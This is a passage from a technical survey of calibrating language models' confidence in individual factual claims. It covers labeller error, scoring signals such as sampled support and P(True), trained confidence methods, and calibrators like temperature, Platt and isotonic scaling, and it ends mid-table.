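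The program had therefore rejected 4.4% of DeepSeek's right answers and 3.3% of Sonnet's. Nobody checked the answers it had accepted, so the audit could only raise the measured accuracy, and some wrong answers may still count as correct.

The second audit covered 100 claims from short biographies written by DeepSeek. Sonnet labelled them using Wikipedia articles, without seeing DeepSeek's confidence. It marked 20 as contradicted, but Meyer and colleagues read those 20 and changed 15 to supported or insufficient. This left 83 claims supported, 5 contradicted and 12 insufficient. Excluding the insufficient claims, DeepSeek's accuracy was 94%. Under Sonnet's original labels, it would have been between 77% and 80%, calculated from these totals.

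### The arithmetic of label errors

Let $a$ be the true share of correct claims, $r$ the rate at which the labeller rejects true claims, and $q$ the rate at which it accepts false ones. Measured accuracy is then

$$a' = a(1-r) + (1-a)q.$$

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for a group of claims, and 95% of them are true. If a fraction $r=0.05$ of the true claims are labelled false and a fraction $q=0.10$ of the false claims are labelled true, measured accuracy is $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.10=0.9075$. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims but looks overconfident by about four percentage points, and a calibrator fitted on these labels would wrongly lower its scores.

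Out of 10,000 claims in this group, the labeller rejects 475 of the 9,500 true ones and 450 of the 500 false ones, so more than half of the claims it labels false are true. When a model is right most of the time, rejecting even a small share of its true claims produces many false alarms relative to the few real errors. This makes it less surprising that 15 of 20 "contradicted" labels were wrong.

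The same error rates have a different effect at other levels of accuracy:

| True share correct | Measured share | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9075 | −0.0425 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | +0.07 |

Measured accuracy is too low above $a=q/(r+q)$, here about 0.67, and too high below it. The labels thus pull both ends of the scale towards the middle. If $r$ and $q$ are known and are the same at every score, the analyst can undo this with

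$$a=\frac{a'-q}{1-r-q}.$$

For the first row, $(0.9075-0.10)/0.85$ gives back 0.95. Estimating $r$ and $q$ requires a hand-checked sample that includes accepted claims as well as rejected ones.

### Agreement between automatic and human labels

Several studies from 2026 compared automatic labels with human ones. Amatya and colleagues checked the labels of VeriScore, which compares each claim with ten search results. *Peerify* (2026) covers claims in peer reviews, *FACTUM* (2026) covers citations in long answers, and *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) covers answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

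| Study | Sample | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | 203 claims | 84% | 0.65 |
| *Peerify* | 300 claims | 90% | 0.87 |
| *FACTUM* | 100 judgements | not reported | 0.68 |
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 1,853 answers | 95% | not reported |

Human labellers also disagree with each other. The kappa between them was 0.71 in *FACTUM* and 0.50 in the VeriScore audit. The 203 claims from that audit are the ones both annotators labelled the same way.

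The overall rates also don't show whether the errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5-mini rejected 8.5% of correct answers, often because they were hedged or incomplete, but accepted only 0.46% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a true accuracy of 0.95 would be measured as 0.87. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. It accepted about 35% of the claims in the Llama biographies. If it were equally accurate across all of them, about 57% of the claims would actually be supported. This estimate is rough because it ignores claims on which the annotators disagreed.

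Changing the automatic labeller, or even its prompt, can also change the result. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), one verifier marked 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another marked 11.0% of the same claims. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o had to choose the more factual of two long answers in two set-ups that differed only in the prompt and the way a program read the reply. It agreed with the reference labels 63% of the time in one set-up and 78% in the other.

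### When the labeller shares the model's misconceptions

The correction formula fails if the labeller tends to accept the same false claims that the answering model is confident about. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence in each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are popular misconceptions. If the labelling model accepts 76 of the true claims and 15 of the misconceptions, measured accuracy is 0.91, and the model appears overconfident by 4 points instead of 15. A labeller with the same 5% error rate on true claims but independent errors and $q=0.10$ would have given an accuracy of 0.78. Testing the calibrator on new claims doesn't reveal the problem if the same model labels those too.

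Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models. Models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

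These judges worked from their own answers, without outside evidence. A labeller given a source should be less prone to this. That is some reassurance about studies such as that of Bouchard and colleagues, where Gemini-2.5-Flash graded its own claims and those of four other models against supplied Wikipedia text. Even with evidence, though, the labels can depend on what else the labeller is shown. When Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4 the deciding passage for each claim, it labelled 54% of claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93%. The shares for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed far less, but it seems safer to show the labeller only the claim and the evidence.

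Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and about half of those errors came from choosing "contradiction" too readily.

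Kim and colleagues recommend using verified answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. For claim labels, that check has to include high-scoring claims that the judge accepted, because misconceptions shared by the judge and the model end up among those claims.

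## Giving each claim a score

A calibrator needs a raw score for each claim as well as a label. The methods below take that score from the language model itself, without looking the claim up. They use the probabilities the model gave to its words, its reply when asked about the claim, or how often it repeats the claim in other answers. (Probes that read a model's internal activations are another option, but they need access to its weights.)

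### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the $T$ tokens that express the claim:

$$s_{\text{token}}(c)=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Here $w_t$ is a token and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. Taking the root keeps long claims from scoring low just because they are long. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but the provider has to release them. A program must also match each claim to the words it came from, since the extractor has usually rephrased it.

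This score cannot separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording. For example, the model splits probability between "The Danube rises in" and "The Danube begins in", although they mean the same thing. *Think Through Uncertainty* used a score of this type as its baseline for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline's AUROC was 0.691 on biographies, 0.591 on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, and only 0.541 on FactBench.

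Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove the doubt about wording. At each token it looks at the most probable alternatives and asks a natural language inference (NLI) model what each would do to the meaning. An NLI model is a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If $E_t$ is the set of tokens that keep the meaning, including the chosen one, and $C_t$ the set that contradict it, the score for a token is

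$$\mathrm{CCP}(w_t)=\frac{\sum_{w\in E_t}P(w\mid w_{<t})}{\sum_{w\in E_t\cup C_t}P(w\mid w_{<t})}$$

and the claim's confidence is the product of these scores over its tokens. Suppose the model has written "The canal opened in" and gives 0.50 to "1992", 0.10 to "1982" and 0.30 to "September". The plain probability of "1992" is 0.50. But "September" would only have started the date differently, so claim-conditioned probability ignores it and gives $0.50/(0.50+0.10)\approx0.83$.

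### Asking whether the claim is true

To compute P(True), a program shows the model the claim, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This takes one short call per claim and requires access to token probabilities. The prompt can contain the claim alone or also include the passage it came from.

The model may put some probability on replies other than "True" and "False", so it helps to divide P(True) by P(True) + P(False). *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) with and without this division on 48,680 ready-made true and false statements in eight languages. Dividing raised the average AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694 and lowered ECE from 0.339 to 0.206.

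Their own method, contrastive factual evidence, turns the question round. It measures how probable the model finds the wording of the claim $y$ after a prompt that introduces a factual statement ($z_1$) and after one that introduces a false statement ($z_0$):

$$E(y)=\log P(y\mid z_1)-\log P(y\mid z_0),\qquad \text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E(y)+\alpha_0)}}$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ is the log-odds that a claim is true before its content is considered, and is zero if true and false claims are equally common. Srey and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the number of tokens. If a claim averages −2.1 per token after the "factual" prompt and −2.5 after the "false" one, then $E=0.4$ and, with $\alpha_0=0$, the confidence is about 0.60. A rare name or an awkward phrase makes the claim less probable under both prompts, so much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Srey and colleagues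 prove that the upper bound on calibration error falls as the errors in the two log-probabilities become more correlated, provided those errors have equal means and variances and $\alpha_0$ is correct.

Contrastive evidence had the lowest average ECE of the methods compared, 0.115. Its average AUROC was 0.689, about the same as that of normalised P(True). Results differed widely between languages. AUROC was 0.778 in English and 0.581 in Hindi, while ECE was 0.158 in English and 0.060 in Hindi, so the Hindi scores were better calibrated but worse at separating true claims from false ones. The average Brier score was 0.2405, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 gets on any data. Despite its low ECE, the method therefore looks more useful for ranking claims, at least in English, than for estimating probabilities. The test used prepared statements, and claims from a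 model's own answers may be harder to score because the model has already assigned them enough probability to generate them.

### Asking for a number

Verbalised confidence needs only the model's text, so it works with models whose providers keep token probabilities private. The model can state its confidence next to each claim as it answers, or in a separate call afterwards. Bouchard and colleagues used a separate call and offered the model six phrases, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%), in steps of 20 points. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* used a rating from 0 to 10.

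Fixed scales like these produce many ties. If a model rates 20 of its 25 claims "almost certain", a reader can't use the score to decide which of those 20 to check first.

A model's measured confidence can also vary widely with the signal used. Yuan and colleagues measured Vicuna-7B's average confidence in the facts in its answers to a set of ambiguous questions. It was 0.54 by P(True), 0.81 when the model stated its confidence as a number, and 0.88 by agreement between sampled answers. Vicuna is an old model, but the example shows why a calibrator fitted on one signal can't be reused for another.

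### Support from other answers

A consistency score is based on asking the model the original question again. The sampling has to involve some randomness, so that the answers differ. If $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the new answers, the claim's score is the average probability, according to an NLI model, that an answer implies the claim:

$$s_{\text{support}}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j\text{ implies }c)$$

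With yes-or-no judgements this is simply the share of answers that contain the claim.

An answer that doesn't mention the claim could count against it or be left out of the calculation. Suppose six of ten answers say that the canal opened in 1992, one says 1982 and three don't mention the date. If those three count against the claim that it opened in 1992, the score is 0.6. If they are left out, the score is $6/7\approx0.86$.

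Leaving out answers that don't mention a claim works much worse than counting them against it, though it seems fairer. In *Atomic Calibration*'s test of Llama3-8B on biographies, counting them against the claim gave an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.642 for leaving them out. Bouchard and colleagues found the same order for all five models they tested, on both data sets. A likely reason is that an invented detail seldom appears in more than one answer, and the others usually omit it rather than contradict it. However, counting omissions against a claim also gives low scores to true but minor details. Agreement tends to be lowest in the middle of an answer, where models give specific details, and higher in the general statements at the beginning and end.

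Claim graphs extend this idea. A program splits all the sampled answers into claims, merges duplicates, and draws a line between each claim and every answer that implies it. It then scores a claim by how central it is in the resulting network. Closeness centrality, for instance, is based on $d(c,v)$, the number of steps from claim $c$ to each other claim or answer $v$:

$$s_{\text{close}}(c)=\frac{m+2(N-1)}{\sum_{v\neq c}d(c,v)}$$

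The numerator is the smallest total distance possible with $m$ answers and $N$ distinct claims. Suppose there are three answers and three claims. Claim A appears in all three answers, B only in the first, and C in the first two. The distances add up to 7 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C. The smallest possible total is 7, so the scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.78.

Simple counting would give scores of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which put the claims in the same order. This agreement may be typical. If all the answers share a claim, every other claim is one step from the answers that contain it and three steps from the rest. Beyond the counts, the graph then adds only information about which claims appear together.

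### Turning the claim into a question

A program can also ask a language model to write a question to which the claim is the answer. For the canal claim, this might be "In what year did the canal between the Danube and the Main open?" The answering model then replies several times, and the score is the average similarity between its first reply and the others:

$$s_{\text{question}}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(a_0,a_j)$$

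where $a_0$ is the first reply, $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the others, and $\eta$ can be an exact match or the probability that two replies don't contradict each other. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups.

Turning a claim into a question works for dates but not for many other claims. "The Danube passes through Vienna" might become "Which city does the Danube pass through?" If the model's answers are "Vienna", "Budapest" and "Belgrade", the claim gets a low score even though all three are correct. "Does the Danube pass through Vienna?" avoids that problem but contains the answer. Bouchard and colleagues think this partly explains why questions worked better for whole sentences than for single claims. A sentence that lists all four capitals on the Danube can become a question with a single correct answer.

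### Access and cost

The table shows the extra work for an answer with 25 claims, using Bouchard and colleagues' settings of either ten sampled answers or one question per claim with six replies to each. It leaves out the initial splitting of the answer into claims.

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra work for 25 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Matching claims to words |
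| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities of the alternatives too | Matching, plus NLI checks of alternatives |
| P(True) | Probability of the reply token | 25 short calls |
| Contrastive evidence | Probabilities of supplied text | 250 readings, with five pairs of prompts |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | 25 short calls, or none if stated in the answer |
| Sampled support | Text only | 10 more answers and 250 comparisons |
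| Claim graph | Text only | 10 more answers, 20 further calls and about 750 comparisons |
| Claim questions | Text only | 175 short calls and 125 comparisons |

The comparisons use a small NLI model and are cheap. For one model and one data set, they took about 2.5 hours for sampled support on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics card, and about 7.5 hours for graphs. (Bouchard and colleagues print about 250 comparisons for claim questions, but five for each of 25 claims makes 125.)

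### Scoring one claim by hand

Consistency scores and direct questions measure different things, so it makes sense to combine them. If $s_{\text{con}}$ is the consistency score and $s_{\text{ver}}$ is the verification score, from P(True) or a stated number, the combined raw score is

$$s=\alpha\,s_{\text{con}}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{ver}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Abbasli and colleagues use this formula too, with $\alpha$ values that belong with their tests.

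For example, six of ten sampled answers contain the claim "The canal between the Danube and the Main opened in 1992", so $s_{\text{con}}=0.6$. When the program asks the model whether the claim is true, the probability of "True" is 0.9. With $\alpha=0.5$, the combined score is $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.9=0.75$. With $\alpha=0.8$, which gives the samples more weight, it is 0.66.

The second signal helps most with details that other answers leave out. Suppose only one of the ten answers mentions that low water forces barges to carry lighter loads, but the model gives "True" a probability of 0.85. Support alone would give this true claim a score of 0.1, while combining the two signals with $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.475. All of these numbers are still raw scores.

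### Which signals rank claims best in long answers

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these signals on long answers. They asked five models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick) to write 500 biographies and to answer 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered each prompt once and then ten more times. Between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct according to Wikipedia, depending on the model and the data set.

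The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, for the best method in each family.

| Signal | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled support | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Claim questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Sampled support was the best method in three of the ten combinations of model and data set. Graphs were best in the other seven, but by less than 0.01, which hardly justifies three times as many comparisons. Claim questions needed the most calls to the language model and gave the poorest ranking overall.

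Even with the best result, 0.80, a false claim scores higher than a true one in one of every five comparisons. The scores are good enough to make filtering worthwhile, but not every high score can be trusted.

Calibration was worse, with only three of 140 combinations of method, model and data set in the published results having an ECE below 0.10. ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 for sampled support and from 0.06 to 0.28 for verbalised confidence. The most extreme case was PageRank, another measure of centrality in the claim graph, which had an AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.71 on Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies. PageRank scores add up to 1 across the graph, so each score is close to zero and the ECE is nearly equal to the share of correct claims. The ranking is still useful, and a calibrator can correct this type of error.

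Ten samples were more than necessary. Increasing the number of sampled answers from one to three raised the AUROC of sampled support by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Using five samples instead of ten would halve the compute needed for the extra answers.

These results may not apply to obscure topics, where models make more mistakes, because the science and geography prompts covered the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. The comparison also left out every method that uses token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether P(True) or claim-conditioned probability would have done better.

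### Which signals rank short answers best

Meyer and colleagues found almost the reverse order. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the trivia questions described in the section on labels and kept 99 of them after their audit. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence in the same reply. A second call showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Meyer and colleagues call this P(True), although it is a number the model writes in its reply, not a token probability. Each model then answered the question three more times, and the agreement score was the share of those answers that matched the original.

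| Signal | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Confidence stated with the answer took the least compute and ranked answers far better than agreement did. Asking for confidence again after the answer improved the ranking for Sonnet but not for DeepSeek. It also made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.776 when 0.909 of its answers were correct.

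The samples are very small, with nine errors from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. If one DeepSeek error moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.11. The ECE values are even less certain, because each bin held only about ten answers. With that few answers, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9 would still differ from the measured accuracy by about 0.07 on average, by chance.

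The wording of the request also affects the score. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again, first in different words and then as the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. Scores differed from those in the original second call by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, and four to nine of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. A calibrator therefore needs to be fitted to scores from the exact prompt that will be used later.

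### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement did poorly partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

A unanimous error, meaning a wrong answer that every sample gives, gets the highest possible score, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. For DeepSeek this limits the AUROC of agreement to $5/9+\tfrac12\times4/9\approx0.78$, and the measured value was 0.765. Nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect ranking therefore comes from the four unanimous errors. More samples would help only if some of them disagreed with those wrong answers. For Sonnet the limit is 0.875 and the measured value was 0.790, so some correct answers must also have been less than unanimous.

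Repeated sampling is useful when a model hasn't learned a fact and its guesses vary, but not when it has learned something false, because every sample comes from the same model. If a model has wrongly learned that the canal opened in 1982, all ten sampled answers may give that date.

Four errors out of nine for DeepSeek and two out of eight for Sonnet are too few to give a reliable rate. The data are consistent with a true rate of unanimous errors from about 14% to 79% for DeepSeek and from 3% to 65% for Sonnet. They do show that unanimous support doesn't prove a claim is correct.

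### Why the two studies disagree

Trivia questions and biographies favour different signals. Every answer to a trivia question has to name something, so a sample can only agree or disagree. Ten sampled biographies of the same person can each include different details, so a detail's absence from other samples is a useful warning that it may be wrong. Much of the strength of sampled support in long answers comes from these omissions, which don't occur in short answers.

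The models differ too. Meyer and colleagues tested models from 2026, while those in the other study were older. *Atomic Calibration* compared self-rating with sampled support in small and large versions of the same models, and the AUROC values suggest that size matters:

| Model | Signal | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Self-rating | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |
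| Llama3-8B | Sampled support | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Llama3-70B | Self-rating | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.812 |
| Llama3-70B | Sampled support | 0.825 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2-7B | Self-rating | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2-7B | Sampled support | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2-72B | Self-rating | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2-72B | Sampled support | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.777 |

On LongFact and WildHallu, a set of topics taken from real conversations with chatbots, self-rating overtook sampled support in the larger models, but sampled support stayed well ahead on biographies. If self-rating has kept improving with newer models, that would explain part of its strong result in 2026.

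The answers also differ in length. A model answering a trivia question has one fact to judge, while an answer with 25 claims contains minor details that the model may find harder to judge. Bouchard and colleagues asked about each claim afterwards and allowed only six possible replies. But length may not be the main reason. DeepSeek also stated a confidence for each biography claim that Meyer and colleagues audited, with five claims per answer. On the claims that Wikipedia could settle, AUROC was 0.884. Mean confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones, but only five claims were contradicted, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90.

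Different labelling rules may add to the difference. Bouchard and colleagues counted a claim as wrong if Wikipedia didn't contain it, while Meyer and colleagues left such claims out. A well-known fact is more likely to appear both in many sampled answers and in a Wikipedia article, so counting claims missing from Wikipedia as errors probably favours sampled support.

The number of samples seems to matter less, since increasing it from three to ten brought small gains in long answers. No study has varied these factors one at a time on current models. Until one does, the safest way to choose a signal is to test several on labelled claims from the intended model and type of question.

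### Do combined signals work better?

*Atomic Calibration* gives the best evidence that combining sampled support with self-rating works better than using either alone. On biographies written by Llama3-8B, sampled support had an AUROC of 0.831 and self-rating 0.711, while their weighted average reached 0.844. On WildHallu, where the two signals were almost equally good (0.820 and 0.798), the average reached 0.870. Combining two forms of self-assessment, such as P(True) and self-rating, did not improve calibration, because their scores are more alike and the second adds little.

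The experimenters also tried to lower the combined score when the two signals disagree. One of their methods, AdjustedAlpha, changes the weight from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\gamma(s_{\text{ver}}-s_{\text{con}})$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Working this through gives

$$s'=s-\gamma\,(s_{\text{ver}}-s_{\text{con}})^2$$

so disagreement always lowers the score, whichever signal is higher. For the canal claim, with $\gamma=0.1$, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.741.

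On the biographies, this method had an ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.109 for the ordinary weighted average, and AUROC rose slightly to 0.852. But with $\gamma=0.1$, the paper's example value, the formula can't lower any score by more than 0.1, and usually lowers it by much less. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore probably comes from tuning $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ on the validation data. Calibrating the ordinary average might have improved ECE as much.

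Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from combining stated confidence with agreement. Averaging the two with equal weights raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.926, but the 95% intervals for both changes included zero. Equal weights are a poor choice when one signal is much better than the other, and finding the right weight requires labelled data.

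### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers who can change a model's weights can train it to give better confidence scores. LoVeC (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, the trained model adds a confidence score to each statement as it writes a long answer, so no further samples or calls are needed.

CURE, the method introduced in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to reason about its uncertainty and then list its claims with a confidence score for each. Training starts with examples in this format. Another language model corrects the scores in these examples to above 0.8 for claims that search results support, about 0.5 where the results are inconclusive, and near 0 for unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to keep its claims relevant and checkable.

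The next stage trains only the model's confidence. The developers make pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence scores, and train the model to prefer the version whose scores fit the labels. In a later stage, they reward the model for making correct claims. The reward is the sum of $z_k-0.6$ over the claims, where $z_k$ is the claim's label. A correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. The training program ignores the tokens that express confidence scores, so this reward doesn't apply to them.

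The developers separated the stages because training for both goals at once made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. As more claims became correct, high confidence was right more often, so training did less to teach the model to identify the incorrect claims. On FactBench, the best version trained for both goals together reached an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.667 for CURE.

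With Llama-3.1-8B, CURE raised AUROC over the token-probability baseline from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. On biographies, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, although the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The developers attribute the baseline's better calibration on biographies to its uniformly low confidence, which matched the model's frequent errors. That could explain a low ECE but not a higher AUROC. The comparison is also imperfect because the trained model makes different claims from the original, which may be easier or harder to rank.

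CURE also raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC on FactBench from 0.512 to 0.661. These values are still lower than those for sampled support in the other studies, though the questions and labels differ. CURE's labels came from VeriScore, whose rejections were often wrong in the audit described earlier, so the model may have learned some of VeriScore's mistakes. After training, the Llama model had an ECE of 0.136 on FactBench and 0.189 on biographies, so even a model trained to state its confidence would need a calibrator.

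## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

To fit a post-hoc calibrator, an analyst picks a family of functions and uses labelled claims to find the one that best maps raw scores $s$ to probabilities $p$. The four usual families differ in how much they assume about the shape of the correction, and so in how many labelled claims they need.

Two of them work with log-odds. The logit turns a probability into a number between minus and plus infinity, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns it back:

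$$\mathrm{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T$, which must be positive:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes scores away from it. For example, a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. Dividing the logit by $T=2$ gives 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.75.

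To fit $T$, a program searches for the value with the lowest log loss on the labelled claims:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[z_i\ln p_i+(1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) picks the $T$ between 0.1 and 100 that gives the lowest ECE, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) suggests minimizing the Brier score. Log loss and the Brier score are safer targets than ECE, which can jump when a claim's confidence crosses the edge of a bin.

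Temperature scaling can't change a score of 0.5, because the logit of 0.5 is 0 and stays 0 whatever $T$ is. If only 30% of the claims scored 0.5 are correct, that score stays miscalibrated at every temperature. Temperature scaling also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it can't correct a shifted base rate.

This matters less for the classifiers on which temperature scaling became popular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues found it matched or beat histogram binning and isotonic regression on many networks. Those networks chose among several classes, and with many classes a high temperature can push the top probability well below 0.5. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the median confidence for choices in the group with the most options was 0.999, and temperature scaling moved the middle 80%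 of those confidences to between 0.41 and 0.93. A claim has only two classes, true and false, so temperature scaling cannot move a claim from 0.999 to below 0.5.

Sampling temperature is different from the calibrator's temperature. It divides the logits of all possible next tokens before the model picks one, so it affects what the model writes. The calibrator's temperature divides the logit of a finished score without changing the text. Raising the sampling temperature makes sampled answers more varied, which lowers consistency scores, so an analyst who changes it has to refit the calibrator.

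### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

$$p=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$$

The slope $a$ corresponds to $1/T$, and $b$ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression of the labels on the logits, again by minimising log loss. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.85$, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.56. No temperature could produce this result, because temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$, although *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) treats the two names as interchangeable.

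Platt scaling and temperature scaling give different results on the 20 claims from the first section. Ten claims had a score of 0.9 and were right 70% of the time, and ten had a score of 0.6 and were right 60% of the time. Fitting Platt scaling gives $a\approx0.25$ and $b\approx0.31$, which maps 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The best temperature is about 2.4, which maps 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.6 to 0.54, so it nearly corrects the overconfident group but makes the other group underconfident.

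Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need care because their logits are infinite. Such scores are common when all ten sampled answers support a claim, or none does. The usual remedy is to clip them, but the result depends on the limit, because 0.99 has a logit of 4.6 and 0.999 has a logit of 6.9. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, avoid the problem by running the regression on the score itself instead of its logit.

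With few labels, even two parameters can be estimated poorly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* adds a penalty that pulls $a$ towards 1 and $b$ towards 0, the values that leave every score unchanged. The calibrator then changes the raw scores only as far as the data justify.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Both scaling methods assume that the correction is a straight line in log-odds. Histogram binning doesn't. It sorts the labelled claims into bins by score, and every new claim receives the share of correct claims in its bin:

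$$p=\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m}z_i\quad\text{for } s \text{ in bin } m$$

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of claims. Bins with few claims give noisy probabilities. If the true rate in a bin is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.13 with ten independent claims and 0.04 with 100. The recipe just mentioned sets a low minimum of ten items per bin.

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It looks for the function with the smallest squared error among all functions that never decrease:

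$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\text{ non-decreasing}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(s_i)-z_i\bigr)^2$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this exactly. It puts the claims in ascending order of score and starts with each label as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, it merges the two and averages all their labels. It stops when the averages no longer decrease anywhere.

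Take eight claims whose labels, in ascending order of score, are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1:

1. The first label, 0, is no higher than the second, 1, so the first claim stays alone.
2. The second label, 1, is higher than the third, 0. The two claims merge, with an average of 1/2.
3. That average is higher than the fourth label, 0. The fourth claim joins the block, and the average falls to 1/3.
4. The fifth label, 1, is higher than the sixth, 0. These two merge at 1/2, which is above 1/3, so the merging stops there.
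5. The last two labels are both 1 and need no change.

The output is 0 for the first claim, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two, and 1 for the last two. The table adds scores to the example and shows the results of Platt scaling and of binning the claims into two groups of four.

| Score | Label | Isotonic | Two bins | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
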